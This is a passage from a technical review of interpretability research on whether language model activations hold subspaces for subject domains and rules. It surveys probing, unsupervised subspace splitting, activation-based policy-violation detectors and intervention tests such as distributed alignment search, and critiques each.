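Roh and colleagues also looked at which tokens activate each dimension most. Among the top 100 tokens for dimension 334, 84% were biological terms in the biology questions and 53% were mathematical terms in the mathematics questions. They describe the dimension as a marker of domain and topic, and found a counterpart in Llama 3.1 8B that ranks fifth for both subjects. But every prompt begins by naming its subject, as in "questions (with answers) about high school biology", and the words "biology" and "mathematics" are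 among the tokens that activate dimension 334 most strongly, so it is partly responding to the label.

Two other dimensions are better candidates for domain specificity. Dimension 2106 responds to words such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation". In biology, 73% of its top tokens were biological terms, while in mathematics most were general words. Dimension 1046 responds to digits and symbols in mathematics, where 34% of its top tokens were numeric and 19% were variables.

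However, the score may pick out dimension 1046 for reasons other than those digits. In a question about the area of a triangle, the dimension's highest layer-averaged value was 0.4, on a digit, and its tenth highest was −6.3. Its large average magnitude there came mostly from tokens on which it was strongly negative, not from the digits it supposedly responds to.

Roh and colleagues offer two tests of specificity. In the first, they compared the variance of three dimensions across subjects:

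| Dimension | Mathematics | Biology | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1046 | 92 | 60 | 73 |
| 2106 | 34 | 80 | 56 |
| 1807 | 57 | 57 | 105 |

Each dimension varies most in the subject that Roh and colleagues assign to it, but is also quite active in the others. Dimension 1807, which they assign to computer science, is also in the top ten for mathematics and biology, where it responds to words like "Answer" and to line breaks.

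The second test compared zeroing a subject's own dimension with zeroing the equally ranked dimension of a randomly chosen subject. At rank 3, zeroing the subject's own dimension lowered the score by 5.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the other subject's. From rank 5 down, the gap was between 0.4 and 1.6 points. So the dimensions are somewhat subject-specific, at least on average. But the comparison starts at rank 3, which leaves out the two dimensions that lower scores most when zeroed. Biology and mathematics also share their third-ranked dimension, so the test cannot distinguish these two subjects at that rank.

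In a final experiment, Roh and colleagues took the average activation on questions that Gemma-2-2B had answered correctly, subtracted the average on questions it had got wrong, and added the result to the stream. Adding it to only the top-scoring dimensions raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average, compared with 1.5 for all dimensions. However, these figures use the best settings for each subject, and the selective method had an extra setting to tune, the number of dimensions. With that number fixed at 100, the selective method gained 1.47 points, slightly less than the 1.51 from using all dimensions. At 500 dimensions it gained 2.07. The top 100 dimensions therefore do not seem to contain a subject's knowledge in a form that makes it easier to improve.

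### Splitting the stream without labels

Researchers who start from labelled subjects can only find structure that matches their labels. Huang and Hahn avoid labels with neighbor distance minimization, their method of rotating the space until activations have close neighbours within each subspace. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the space into small subspaces of equal size, with at least 32 dimensions each in a language model.
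2. Multiply every activation by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space, and cut the result into pieces, one for each subspace.
3. For each piece of each activation, find the nearest neighbour among the same pieces of other activations.
4. Adjust R to reduce the distances to these neighbours, and repeat from step 2.
5. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of subspaces, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions and merge pairs above a threshold. Stop when no such pair remains.

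For N activations, R minimises

loss = (1/N) × sum over subspaces and activations of the distance to the nearest neighbour

Suppose the stream has two numbers. The first is 1 for medicine and 2 for law, and the second is 1 for a question and 2 for a statement. Four texts cover the combinations (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). If each number forms its own subspace, every text has a neighbour at distance zero in each subspace, and the loss is 0. Rotating the space by 45 degrees first makes each new number mix subject with sentence type. This raises the loss to 0.71, so the method would select the original axes.

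Huang and Hahn also justify the method through entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of points is. Total correlation measures the dependence among all the subspaces X₁, X₂ and so on:

total correlation = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … − H(all subspaces together)

where H is entropy. Rotation does not change the last term. Shorter distances between neighbours indicate lower entropy in the individual subspaces, so minimising them should make the subspaces more independent. This argument works even if features do not come in neat groups.

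In the toy network with 40 features in 12 dimensions, the method recovered the two groups as two six-dimensional subspaces. It did slightly worse on larger toy networks, where R sometimes got stuck with two groups mixed in one subspace. Five tests in GPT-2 Small each measured how concentrated the effect of swapping one piece of information was in a single subspace. Huang and Hahn consider a score above 0.6 satisfactory. Unadjusted for subspace size, the scores ranged from 0.89 for the identity of the previous token to 0.50 for a name. Clusters of sparse-autoencoder directions did better on two of the five tests, including the name, where they scored 0.74.

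The most relevant result for domains is qualitative. To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn project one activation onto it and search about a million stored activations for those whose projections point in nearly the same direction. They tried this with an occurrence of the word "a" in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. In one subspace the matches were other occurrences of "a", and in another they were words that followed "under". In a third they were tokens at about the same position in the text, and in a fourth they were tokens from texts about licences and permissions. The fourth subspace also represented the topic for other inputs.

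If this holds more widely, medicine and law are two values of one topic variable and occupy different parts of the same subspace. The behaviour of dimension 334 is consistent with this, as is the theoretical argument that features which rarely occur together can share space with little interference. The evidence is thin because it comes from examples in a small 2019 model. Huang and Hahn note that a subspace's meaning can vary with context, and they found no clear interpretation for some of the small subspaces. A direct test would be to train a separate probe on each subspace to distinguish medical from legal text, and check whether the probe on the topic subspace does much better than probes on other subspaces of the same size.

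In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the subspace for facts from memory has 256 dimensions, and the separate subspace for facts from the prompt has 64. Each serves a way of obtaining an answer that could apply to any subject, so neither is a domain subspace.

The result also depends on which texts are used. The method merges subspaces that carry a lot of information about each other, so it could combine two variables that are merely correlated in the sample. If all the medical texts were examination questions and all the legal ones were contracts, subject and format could end up in the same subspace.

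### Vocabulary, format and difficulty

These studies show that a text's domain can be decoded from activations, at least when the text is a clear example of that domain. The classifier or score may be responding to vocabulary, format or difficulty rather than subject, because texts on different subjects usually differ in these ways too.

To check whether a probe relies only on vocabulary, researchers usually train a second classifier that sees only the text. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compared several such classifiers with a probe that identifies the type of each step in a model's written reasoning. The probe beat the best text-only classifier by 0.041 to 0.097 in AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The activations thus held some extra information, but much of the information needed to identify a step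 was in the words alone.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) used a harder test, with 220 queries whose wording is misleading about which capabilities they require. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified 79% correctly, compared with about 62% for the text-only classifiers. A similar test of whether a medicine probe detects more than vocabulary might include "His lips are blue and he can't keep anything down", which has no technical terms, and "The court heard that the surgeon had prescribed the wrong dose", which has medical words but belongs in a law report.

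Researchers can also check whether a probe succeeds only because it is flexible enough to fit any labels. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) separated mathematical prompts from factual-recall prompts almost perfectly, and a single direction did as well as all 1,024 dimensions. The same kind of probe fell to chance with random labels, so flexibility alone does not explain the result, though differences in vocabulary between the two kinds of prompt still could. A stricter version of the check, which *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) credits to Hewitt and Liang (2019), gives each word type a random label and tests whether the probe can memorise the pairing.

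A probe can reach perfect accuracy from differences in task format alone. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, with 250 questions of each type. Accuracy reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. They then used regression to remove the parts of the activations that they could predict from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation between the three types.

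That conclusion goes too far. Each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, so removing the dataset label also removes the difference between the types. Accuracy would have collapsed even if the model had a direction for deduction. Sahoo and colleagues do show that a design with one dataset per class cannot distinguish the two explanations. The same problem affects a domain probe trained on medicine from one dataset and law from another. A better design would use at least two formats for each domain, for example by training the probe on exam questions about medicine and law and testing it on clinical notes and contracts. Saglam and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using only abstracts, and Roh and colleagues by using a single prompt template.

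Difficulty has received less attention in studies of domains. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) found that probes can read a question's level in Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of cognitive complexity that starts at simple recall, and that they do so better than classifiers that see only the text. A probe trained to separate MMLU's elementary mathematics questions from its professional medicine questions could therefore succeed by detecting how demanding each question is. MMLU allows a partial control because it has both high-school and college questions in biology and mathematics. If a probe trained on the high-school questions detects subject rather than difficulty, it should still tell biology from mathematics when the questions in either subject are replaced with college-level ones.

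## Reading policies from activations

A rule has a subject and sets a requirement about it. Under the rule "never recommend a dose", the answers "ask your pharmacist" and "take two tablets" are both about doses, but only the second breaks the rule. A probe that detects talk of medicines would flag both. Reading a policy from activations requires separating answers on the same subject by whether they comply, and then showing that the model itself applies the rule. The evidence differs a good deal between written policies, trained behaviours and output policies.

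### Scoring answers against a written policy

Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, treat violations as outliers. They measure how compliant answers vary inside a model and flag answers whose activations lie too far from the average. Their main test is DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations between users and assistants, each with its own list of rules. In one example, the assistant may give discounts of up to 15% on request. A customer with a quote of $10,005 asks for $8,504, the assistant refuses, and the conversation counts as a violation. (Strictly, 15% off would be $8,504.25, so the label depends on rounding.)

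The method has five steps:

1. For each rule, GPT-4o writes prompts with a compliant and a violating response. DynaBench has 12 categories of rule, and each category gets 100 examples, of which 20% are set aside.
2. An open model processes the compliant responses from the other 80%. The activation at the last token is recorded after every block.
3. At each block, one computes the average activation μ and finds the 15 perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … along which compliant responses vary most, with variances λ₁, λ₂, …
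4. The score of a new activation x is its distance from μ within these directions, measured in standard deviations:

score = √[(u₁·(x − μ))²/λ₁ + … + (u₁₅·(x − μ))²/λ₁₅]

5. The examples set aside determine which block to use and where to put the threshold. The threshold maximises the share of violations flagged minus the share of compliant responses flagged.

Dividing by the variances is called whitening. Suppose compliant responses have a standard deviation of 3 along one direction and 1 along another. An activation 3 units from the average scores 1 if it differs along the first direction, which is unremarkable, but 3 if it differs along the second. Whitening is equivalent to choosing a new inner product under which compliant responses vary equally in all 15 directions.

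These 15 directions describe how compliant responses differ from one another. A violation that moved the activation only at right angles to them would not change the score. The score also discards the direction of the deviation, so it cannot be used to identify the broken rule, and an odd but compliant answer can score as high as a violation.

The table gives results on DynaBench's test set. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of violations caught, and 100 is perfect.

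| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Linear probes, one per category | 44.7 |
| One linear probe for all categories | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted with the rules | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted with the rules | 70.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B, fine-tuned to detect violations | 73.1 |
| Whitening on Mistral 7B | 66.8 |
| Whitening on Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6 |
| Whitening on Qwen3-8B | 78.4 |
| Whitening on Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0 |

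The top score of 86.0 is uncertain. Rachmil and colleagues give Qwen2.5-7B only 82.2 in a comparison with other outlier scores, and their claimed 9.1-point lead over fine-tuned detectors fits the lower figure.

Reading Qwen3-8B's activations worked much better than asking the model for a verdict. The same was true of DynaGuard-1.7B, a smaller fine-tuned detector, whose own verdicts scored 65.2 while whitening on its activations scored 77.6. Activations therefore seem to hold information about compliance that the model's answer does not reflect. The comparison with prompted models isn't quite even, though, because whitening also had labelled examples for every category.

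The comparison most relevant to subspaces is with Mahalanobis distance, an older measure that applies the same whitening to all directions instead of the top 15. It scored 67.2 on Qwen2.5-7B and 65.8 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 82.2 and 74.3 for the restricted version. Restricting the score to a few directions clearly helps, but this may be only because their variances are easier to estimate. At most 80 compliant responses are too few to determine the variance along some 4,000 directions, and dividing by tiny, badly estimated variances adds noise. On Llama, any number of directions from 10 to 50 gave an F1 between 72.4 and 76.7. A control with 15 random directions would show whether the top ones help for any reason other than being easy to estimate.

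The categories also don't seem to need separate regions. Using one set of statistics for all 12 categories gave a score of 67, and using separate statistics for each gave 75, but merging related categories into four groups gave 82. The larger groups presumably also had more examples each, which would improve the estimates.

DynaBench supplies finished conversations, so Rachmil and colleagues ran them through a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, and computed these scores from its activations. Qwen2.5-7B may represent a refused discount differently from a granted one, but nobody trained it to grant discounts of up to 15%. The result is evidence that a model can recognise violations of a rule it wasn't trained to follow.

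False alarms vary widely by category:

| Category | Share of test set | Compliant conversations flagged | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User experience | 19.7% | 15% | 12% |
| Regulations | 15.7% | 14% | 3% |
| HIPAA (US health privacy law) | 8.5% | 41% | 3% |
| Information leakage | 2.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Transactions | 0.5% | 83% | 0% |

A false-alarm rate of 15% would make the detector hard to use in practice. If one conversation in a hundred broke a rule and the detector caught 90% of violations, fewer than 6% of its alerts would be genuine. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase missed violations, and Rachmil and colleagues leave a systematic test of low false-alarm rates to future work.

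They also tried the method on 50 records of an assistant using an airline's booking tools, half of which broke the airline's rules. With the original threshold, F1 was 67, the same as flagging every record. The method still scored a violation above a compliant record 87% of the time, and resetting the threshold with 14 labelled records raised F1 to 86. However, they ran this procedure with up to 50 labelled records, the size of the whole set, so they presumably chose and tested the thresholds on overlapping data.

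### A slot for every rule

Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, give each rule its own subspace by training a new space for the purpose. They fine-tune a Qwen2.5 model with LoRA, together with a component that turns the text of each rule into eight perpendicular directions in a space of 256 dimensions. These eight directions form the rule's slot. The same model turns a question and its answer into a vector z of length one in the same space. For a slot with basis Uₚ, the evidence that the answer breaks rule p is

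energy = ‖Uₚᵀz‖²

The energy in a slot is the squared length of the projection of z onto that slot. It is 0 if z is perpendicular to the slot and 1 if z lies inside it. The final verdict, safe or unsafe, depends only on seven summary numbers, including the highest and average energy. Training rewards correct verdicts and high energy in the slots of the rules that annotators marked as broken, and it penalises overlap between slots.

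In the largest version, the slots still cannot all be perpendicular, because 77 rules from five safety datasets, with eight directions each, make 616 directions in 256 dimensions. Bei and colleagues' lower bound implies an average overlap of at least 0.019 between slots, while random slots would average 8/256, or 0.031. The penalty can therefore reduce overlap somewhat below chance, but not to zero.

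The trained slots are fairly specific. On 400 unsafe answers, the average energy was 0.618 in the slots of the broken rules and 0.098 in the others. A random vector would average 0.031 in any slot, so the other slots still had about three times the energy expected by chance. Some of this excess is expected because the datasets have rules on similar harms. PolicyMem detected unsafe answers with an average F1 of 88.7, using a separate 3-billion-parameter system for each dataset, compared with 86.3 for the best existing guard model. It was also much better than a prompted Qwen3-8B at ranking the broken rules first, with a mean average precision of 0.86 compared with 0.59.

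Detecting a violation hardly depends on having a slot for the broken rule. Bei and colleagues trained versions on four of the datasets and tested them on the fifth, with no slots for the fifth dataset's rules. When they used only the highest energy in any remaining slot, AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.930. In another experiment, they added slots for the Aegis 2.0 dataset's rules from the rules' descriptions alone. Detection reached 92% of the fully trained level, but mean average precision for identifying the broken rule was only 0.27. With 50 labelled examples per rule, mean average precision recovered to 93% of the fully trained level.

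All five datasets concern harmful content, so an answer that breaks an unfamiliar rule probably looks much like one that breaks a familiar rule. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in refusal categories, where removing one category's subspace affected the other categories almost as much as the one it belonged to. In PolicyMem, labelled examples make the slots specific. Training creates both the space and the slots, so their separation is not evidence that an ordinary Qwen2.5 model has a subspace for each rule.

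### The same subject, four behaviours

For a trained behaviour, the difficulty is that models can recognise the same subject and respond to it quite differently. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, a study of the attention heads that link detection to refusal, describes such a case. Human reviewers classified 128 Chinese-language answers from four models to questions that are politically sensitive in China. Probes for political sensitivity did well in all four:

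| Model | Main types of answer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Propaganda 94%, accurate 3% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Propaganda 78%, evasive 41% | 93.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | Accurate 88%, refusal 12% | 94.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | Evasive 59%, accurate 34% | 99.0% |

An answer could have more than one label, which is why the figures for DeepSeek add up to more than 100%.

The probe results come from a companion study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), which used a different set of 48 questions. Half were about six sensitive subjects, including Tiananmen, Tibet and COVID, and the other half were matched controls. A linear classifier fitted to all 48 reached 100% accuracy in every model, at every layer tested. Classifiers for food versus technology did too. In Qwen3-8B, so did classifiers fitted to randomly shuffled labels, from the third layer on. With only 48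 points in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit even random labels, so perfect accuracy on the fitted questions is not evidence that the model represents the distinction.

Frank therefore held out one subject at a time. For example, a probe trained on Tibet, Tiananmen and three other subjects was tested on questions about Xinjiang. Probes with shuffled labels scored about 50%, the chance level. The real probes kept the accuracies in the table, so they had learned something that applies across the sensitive subjects.

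The exact figures deserve less confidence, because Frank chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results. Averaged over a band of middle layers fixed in advance, accuracy was 78.8% for GLM-4-9B and 83.3% for Phi-4-mini. The test groups are also small. Frank reports two to eight questions per group, for a total of only 24, but an accuracy of 94% on Tiananmen is possible with 16 questions and not with eight. If the groups were twice the stated size, 99.0% would correspond to one error in 48 questions.

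It is also unclear what the probes detect. The controls concern topics unconnected with the Chinese Communist Party, so a direction for China in general might do nearly as well as one for political sensitivity. A harder test would compare sensitive questions about China, such as those about Tiananmen in 1989, with harmless ones, such as those about the opening hours of the Forbidden City. Frank found that the same keyword produced different scores at layer 16 of Qwen3-8B depending on how the question framed it, which is some evidence against simple keyword detection.

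Even a perfect probe for political sensitivity would not show whether a model has been trained to censor a subject, or how. Microsoft presumably had no reason to train Phi-4-mini on Chinese censorship rules, yet the probe for Phi-4-mini did exactly as well as the one for Qwen2.5-7B, a model that produced propaganda almost every time.

### Partisan features before and after instruction tuning

Comparing one model before and after training could show more directly what a policy behaviour adds. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and match human preferences. The base model often takes sides. For example, it continued "Medicare for All would" with a claim that it would be a disaster, while the Instruct model described the proposal neutrally.

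Tam used a direction from an earlier logistic regression that distinguished Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress. The regression was trained on the Instruct model's activations for 190,491 tweets and had an AUROC of 0.935 at layer 18. Tam projected both models' activations on 84 new prompts onto this direction. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.235 in the base model and 0.07 in the Instruct model. The smaller spread in the Instruct model could mean that training compressed a partisan signal. However, as Tam acknowledges, the direction came from the Instruct model, so the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all.

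Tam trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 directions on the tweets, then read the tweets that activated the most partisan directions. Five of these directions had recognisable political content, such as attacks on Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. Tam calls them "policy features", meaning public policy rather than rules for the model. In the Instruct model, all five were exactly zero on all 84 prompts.

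The features were rarely active in the base model either, so 84 prompts are too few to make this result decisive. The anti-Biden feature was active on the prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The abortion-and-guns feature was active on six prompts, three of which were about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

The Instruct model also used far fewer of the autoencoder's features, 244 across all the prompts compared with 706 in the base model. Only one of the 20 most partisan features was ever active. Training may have suppressed political content in particular, or it may have changed the activations so much that features learned from tweets no longer describe them well. Prompt format could also contribute. If the Instruct model received the prompts in chat format, they would all end with the same formatting markers, which alone could make its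 activations more alike. Running both models on identical text would rule this out.

The partisan direction reflects more than party. The Instruct model's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side of zero, although its answers were balanced. Tam attributes about a fifth of this score to a feature for formal, numbered text, a style more common in the Republican tweets. Another two-thirds (0.114) comes from a constant in the autoencoder, which Tam interprets as the position of the average congressional tweet. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the tweets' scores, which average −0.086 for Democrats and 0.080 for Republicans, because no mixture of the two could average 0.114.

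Tam also added single feature directions to the activations while the models wrote. With the anti-Biden direction, the base model called federal diversity programmes a joke, while the Instruct model described them neutrally. Tam concludes that training severed the path from the partisan directions to the output. Some of that path must remain, however, because earlier work reversed the Instruct model's stance on some prompts by pushing along the full direction. Even at the highest strength, the two political features moved the partisan score by at most 1.5, compared with 12 for the full direction, so the Instruct model may need a stronger push or a different combination of features.

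### Internal policies at every block

An output policy can be read from any block, because the model's final matrix turns any vector in the stream into a score for each token. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, call the resulting probabilities an internal policy. If hₗ is the stream after block l and E is the final matrix, then

internal policy at block l = softmax(E hₗ)

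where softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. The technique is known as the logit lens. Tan and colleagues also apply it to the output of a single attention or feed-forward part.

The entropy of an internal policy is high when many tokens have similar probabilities and zero when one token is certain. In all the Qwen and Llama models examined, entropy was high in early blocks and close to zero by the last block. It fell gradually in the Qwen models but approached zero only in the last three blocks of the Llama models. In Qwen3-4B, the feed-forward parts raised entropy in blocks 1–6, left it about the same in blocks 7–26 and lowered it in blocks 27–36. The attention parts were less consistent within a model family, raising entropy throughout the Qwen3 models but lowering it throughout Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

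As written, the formula omits the normalisation that the model applies before its final matrix, so entropy depends on the vector's length as well as its direction. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, scores of 1, 0 and 0 give an entropy of 0.98. A vector ten times as long in the same direction gives scores of 10, 0 and 0, and an entropy of 0.001. If the stream grows longer from block to block, as running sums tend to, some of the apparent narrowing could come from length alone. Repeating the measurement with the normalisation included would show how much of it does.

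Tan and colleagues then trained internal policies directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the probability of tokens from successful answers in the model's final output, but they raised it in the internal policy at one block. Training the policy at block 6 of Qwen3-4B changes only the first six blocks and the token matrices, because later blocks don't affect its distribution. The state after block 6 became more similar to the states of the last blocks, which they interpret as the early blocks acquiring higher-level reasoning features. Too much of this training made the full model worse at predicting text. Training the penultimate block's policy instead led to repetitive and overlong answers.

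Tan and colleagues' final method therefore trains the internal policy briefly and then switches to the full model. They report that this works better than conventional reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks, including AIME competition problems. If so, it can be useful for early blocks to learn to predict the answer sooner. But this doesn't require a subspace for any particular rule, and the model never chooses a token from the distribution at block 6.

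### What a rule is about and what it requires

Models that receive rules as text can recognise a suspicious subject without applying the rule. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting only the rule that a conversation broke, which changed the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it could reason first. DynaGuard-8B, the best fine-tuned detector in the whitening comparison, did so in only 36%. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole list of rules, the models called almost everything safe. Their verdicts evidently depended on whether there were any rules, but often not on the particular rule that the conversation broke.

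The same test would work on activations. One could show a model the same conversation, in which an assistant offers 10% off, under a rule that allows discounts and under one that forbids them. A direction that represents the topic of discounts should respond equally both times, while a subspace that encodes the rule should respond differently. That difference should reverse if the assistant refuses the discount instead. Rachmil and colleagues' use of whitening can't provide this evidence because they fit the statistics to examples of one fixed set of rules. Frank's probes don't test compliance either, because they separate sensitive questions from other questions before the model has answered.

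A policy learned in training has no text to delete or swap, unlike one written in a prompt. The nearest equivalent is to train copies of one model on opposite rules about the same subject, using the same questions and answer format. If a probe for the subject works equally well in both copies but their answers differ, the rule must be carried either by other directions or by how later blocks use the directions the probe found.

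## Testing a subspace by intervention

To test whether later blocks use what a probe has found, researchers remove the part of an activation that lies in the subspace or replace it with the corresponding part from another run. They then check whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Both tests can give false positives and false negatives about whether the model normally uses the subspace.

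### Removing, keeping and swapping

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, use three basic operations. If B holds the subspace's directions and h is the activation at some block and token, then

removal: h becomes h − BBᵀh

isolation: h becomes BBᵀh

swap: h becomes h + BBᵀ(h′ − h)

where h′ is the activation at the same place in another run. If removal makes the right answer much less likely, the model needed something in the subspace. Isolation asks whether the subspace is sufficient on its own, which is a severe test because it deletes everything else. A swap asks whether the subspace's content is sufficient to change the answer while the rest of the activation stays as it was.

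For example, take h = (5, 0, 2), h′ = (5, 5, 0) and the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The components of h and h′ along u are 3 and 7, so the swap adds 4u to h and gives (7.4, 3.2, 2). The result has the same component along u as h′, but keeps the third coordinate of h.

Xu and colleagues apply these operations to models that infer a word from a description, such as "moon" from "Earth's natural satellite", after seeing a few examples. They corrupt the example descriptions, the example words or the final description, then swap in the subspace's content from an intact run. Their score is the share of the correct word's lost log-probability that the swap restores. If corruption lowers the log-probability from −0.5 to −4.5 and the swap raises it to −1.5, the score is 0.75. Comparing scores across the kinds of corruption shows which information passes through the subspace.

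Removal can mislead because zero is not always a neutral value. Suppose an activation's component along a direction is 10 when a rule forbids something and 9 when it doesn't. Setting it to zero puts the model in a state that no prompt produces, and that alone may change the output. Swapping largely avoids this problem because it uses a value the model itself produced, although that value may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the activation.

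### Distributed alignment search

Instead of taking the subspace from a probe or from average differences, one can search for the subspace that makes a swap succeed. This is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their reason for searching is that a model may spread a variable over many neurons, so that swapping individual neurons would miss it. The procedure is as follows:

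1. Choose a block, a token position and a rank k, and start with k random perpendicular directions.
2. Run a target prompt and a source prompt, and swap the subspace's content from the source run into the target run.
3. Compute the probability of the answer that the swap should produce.
4. Adjust the directions to raise this probability, keeping them perpendicular and leaving the model's own weights fixed. Repeat from step 2 with other pairs.
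5. Measure how often the swap produces the intended answer on pairs that played no part in the search.

DAS optimises the same result that is then used as evidence. A rank-4 subspace in 4,096 dimensions has 16,384 adjustable numbers, and the search may fit them to only a few hundred pairs. Wu and colleagues therefore insist on many training examples and a separate test set. They also warn that the search may find something trivial. For example, if the source prompt is about the Colosseum and the intended answer is "Rome", any subspace that carries the word "Rome" into the target run will produce that answer, whether or not the model uses the subspace to work out locations.

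DAS can also help locate where a block writes information. Wu and colleagues fitted separate directions at several points in GPT-2 for the order of two names in a sentence. The swap succeeded about 11% of the time on the stream entering block 8 (counting from 0), 48% on the output of that block's attention part and 69% on the stream leaving the block. The attention part of block 8 therefore seems to write most of the information. But the swap succeeded 0% of the time with directions fitted to one attention head at a time, and less than 20% with the two most important heads together.

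### Controls

The usual control, a random subspace of the same rank, is weak because swapping its content barely changes the activation. A random rank-4 subspace in 4,096 dimensions contains on average only 0.1% of the squared length of the difference between two activations. A fairer control makes a random change of the same size as the real one and repeats this over many draws. In one experiment in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a steering direction changed the answer in 48% of cases, while twenty random directions of the same length changed it in 16% to 58% of cases, depending on the direction. With only one random draw, the steering direction could have looked either much more effective than a random one or less effective.

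Random changes of the same size as the intervention mostly point in directions to which the model may not respond. A subspace for an unrelated concept is a stricter control because the model is more likely to respond to changes in it. Repeating the intervention at other layers checks whether the chosen layer matters. It is also useful to apply the same change to a prompt that lacks the relevant information, where there should be nothing to restore.

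### A dosage rule from start to verdict

Suppose a researcher claims that a rank-4 subspace at block 16 of a 32-block model carries the rule "never recommend a dose". The numbers in this example are made up.

The researcher writes 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask how much of a drug to take, but one begins with an instruction never to recommend a dose and the other with permission to recommend one. The model states a dose in 4% of its answers under the ban, 95% with permission, and 90% with neither.

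The researcher runs DAS on 200 pairs of prompts, using the activation after block 16 at the last token of the prompt. In each pair, the source and target prompts ask about different drugs. If the swap transfers permission from a question about paracetamol to a run about ibuprofen, the model should state a dose of ibuprofen. A dose of paracetamol would mean the swap had transferred the answer instead of the permission.

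The researcher tests the subspace on the other 100 pairs, which use new drugs and new wording. One test replaces the subspace's content with its content from the permitted run, and a separate test removes the subspace. If the subspace carries the ban, removing it should bring the model closer to the 90% it shows without instructions. The researcher also removes the subspace in runs with other rules and in two examinations, which check that it doesn't hold medical knowledge or general ability.

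| Measurement | No intervention | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses under the ban, permission swapped in | 4% | 88% | 86% |
| Doses under the ban, subspace removed | 4% | 79% | 81% |
| Doses under the ban, highest of 20 random changes of equal size | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| Doses under the ban, subspace for answer length removed | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| Doses under the ban, same procedure at block 4 | 4% | 6% | 7% |
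| Breaches of "never give legal advice", subspace removed | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Breaches of "never name a brand", subspace removed | 6% | 8% | 64% |
| Medical examination score, subspace removed | 70% | 69% | 68% |
| General examination score, subspace removed | 65% | 65% | 64% |

Pattern A supports the claim. Removal and swapping both work on new questions, none of the controls has much effect, the model still follows the other two rules, and the examination scores barely change. The model therefore uses the subspace, which is specific relative to these two rules and separable from what the examinations measure. We still don't know whether it is stable.

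Pattern B refutes the claim, although its first five rows look just as good, because removing the subspace also makes the model give legal advice and name brands. The subspace therefore carries something like general obedience to prohibitions, though removing it still leaves the examination scores largely unchanged. A study that measured only the target behaviour and general benchmarks would have reported a dosage subspace in both cases.

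### Patches that open an unused pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show that a swap can succeed by making the model do something it never does on ordinary inputs. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers and returns one output:

hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

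The output doesn't depend on the first hidden number, so that number is disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it weren't always zero. The third carries x to the output.

The next swap is along the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the disconnected number with the dormant one. If the target input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the swap produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had replaced x, even though the third number, which normally carries x, is still 1. The two runs differ along v only because of the disconnected number, and the swap turns that difference into a change in the dormant one.

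More generally, if v combines a disconnected direction and a dormant direction d in equal parts, and W is the matrix that reads the vector, then

change in what W writes = ½ × (difference along the disconnected direction) × Wd

Swapping along either direction alone would do nothing. Testing on held-out data would not reveal that the result is misleading, because in the small network the swap works for every pair of inputs. Removing v would not reveal it either. Projecting v out of (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0, so v appears necessary as well as sufficient.

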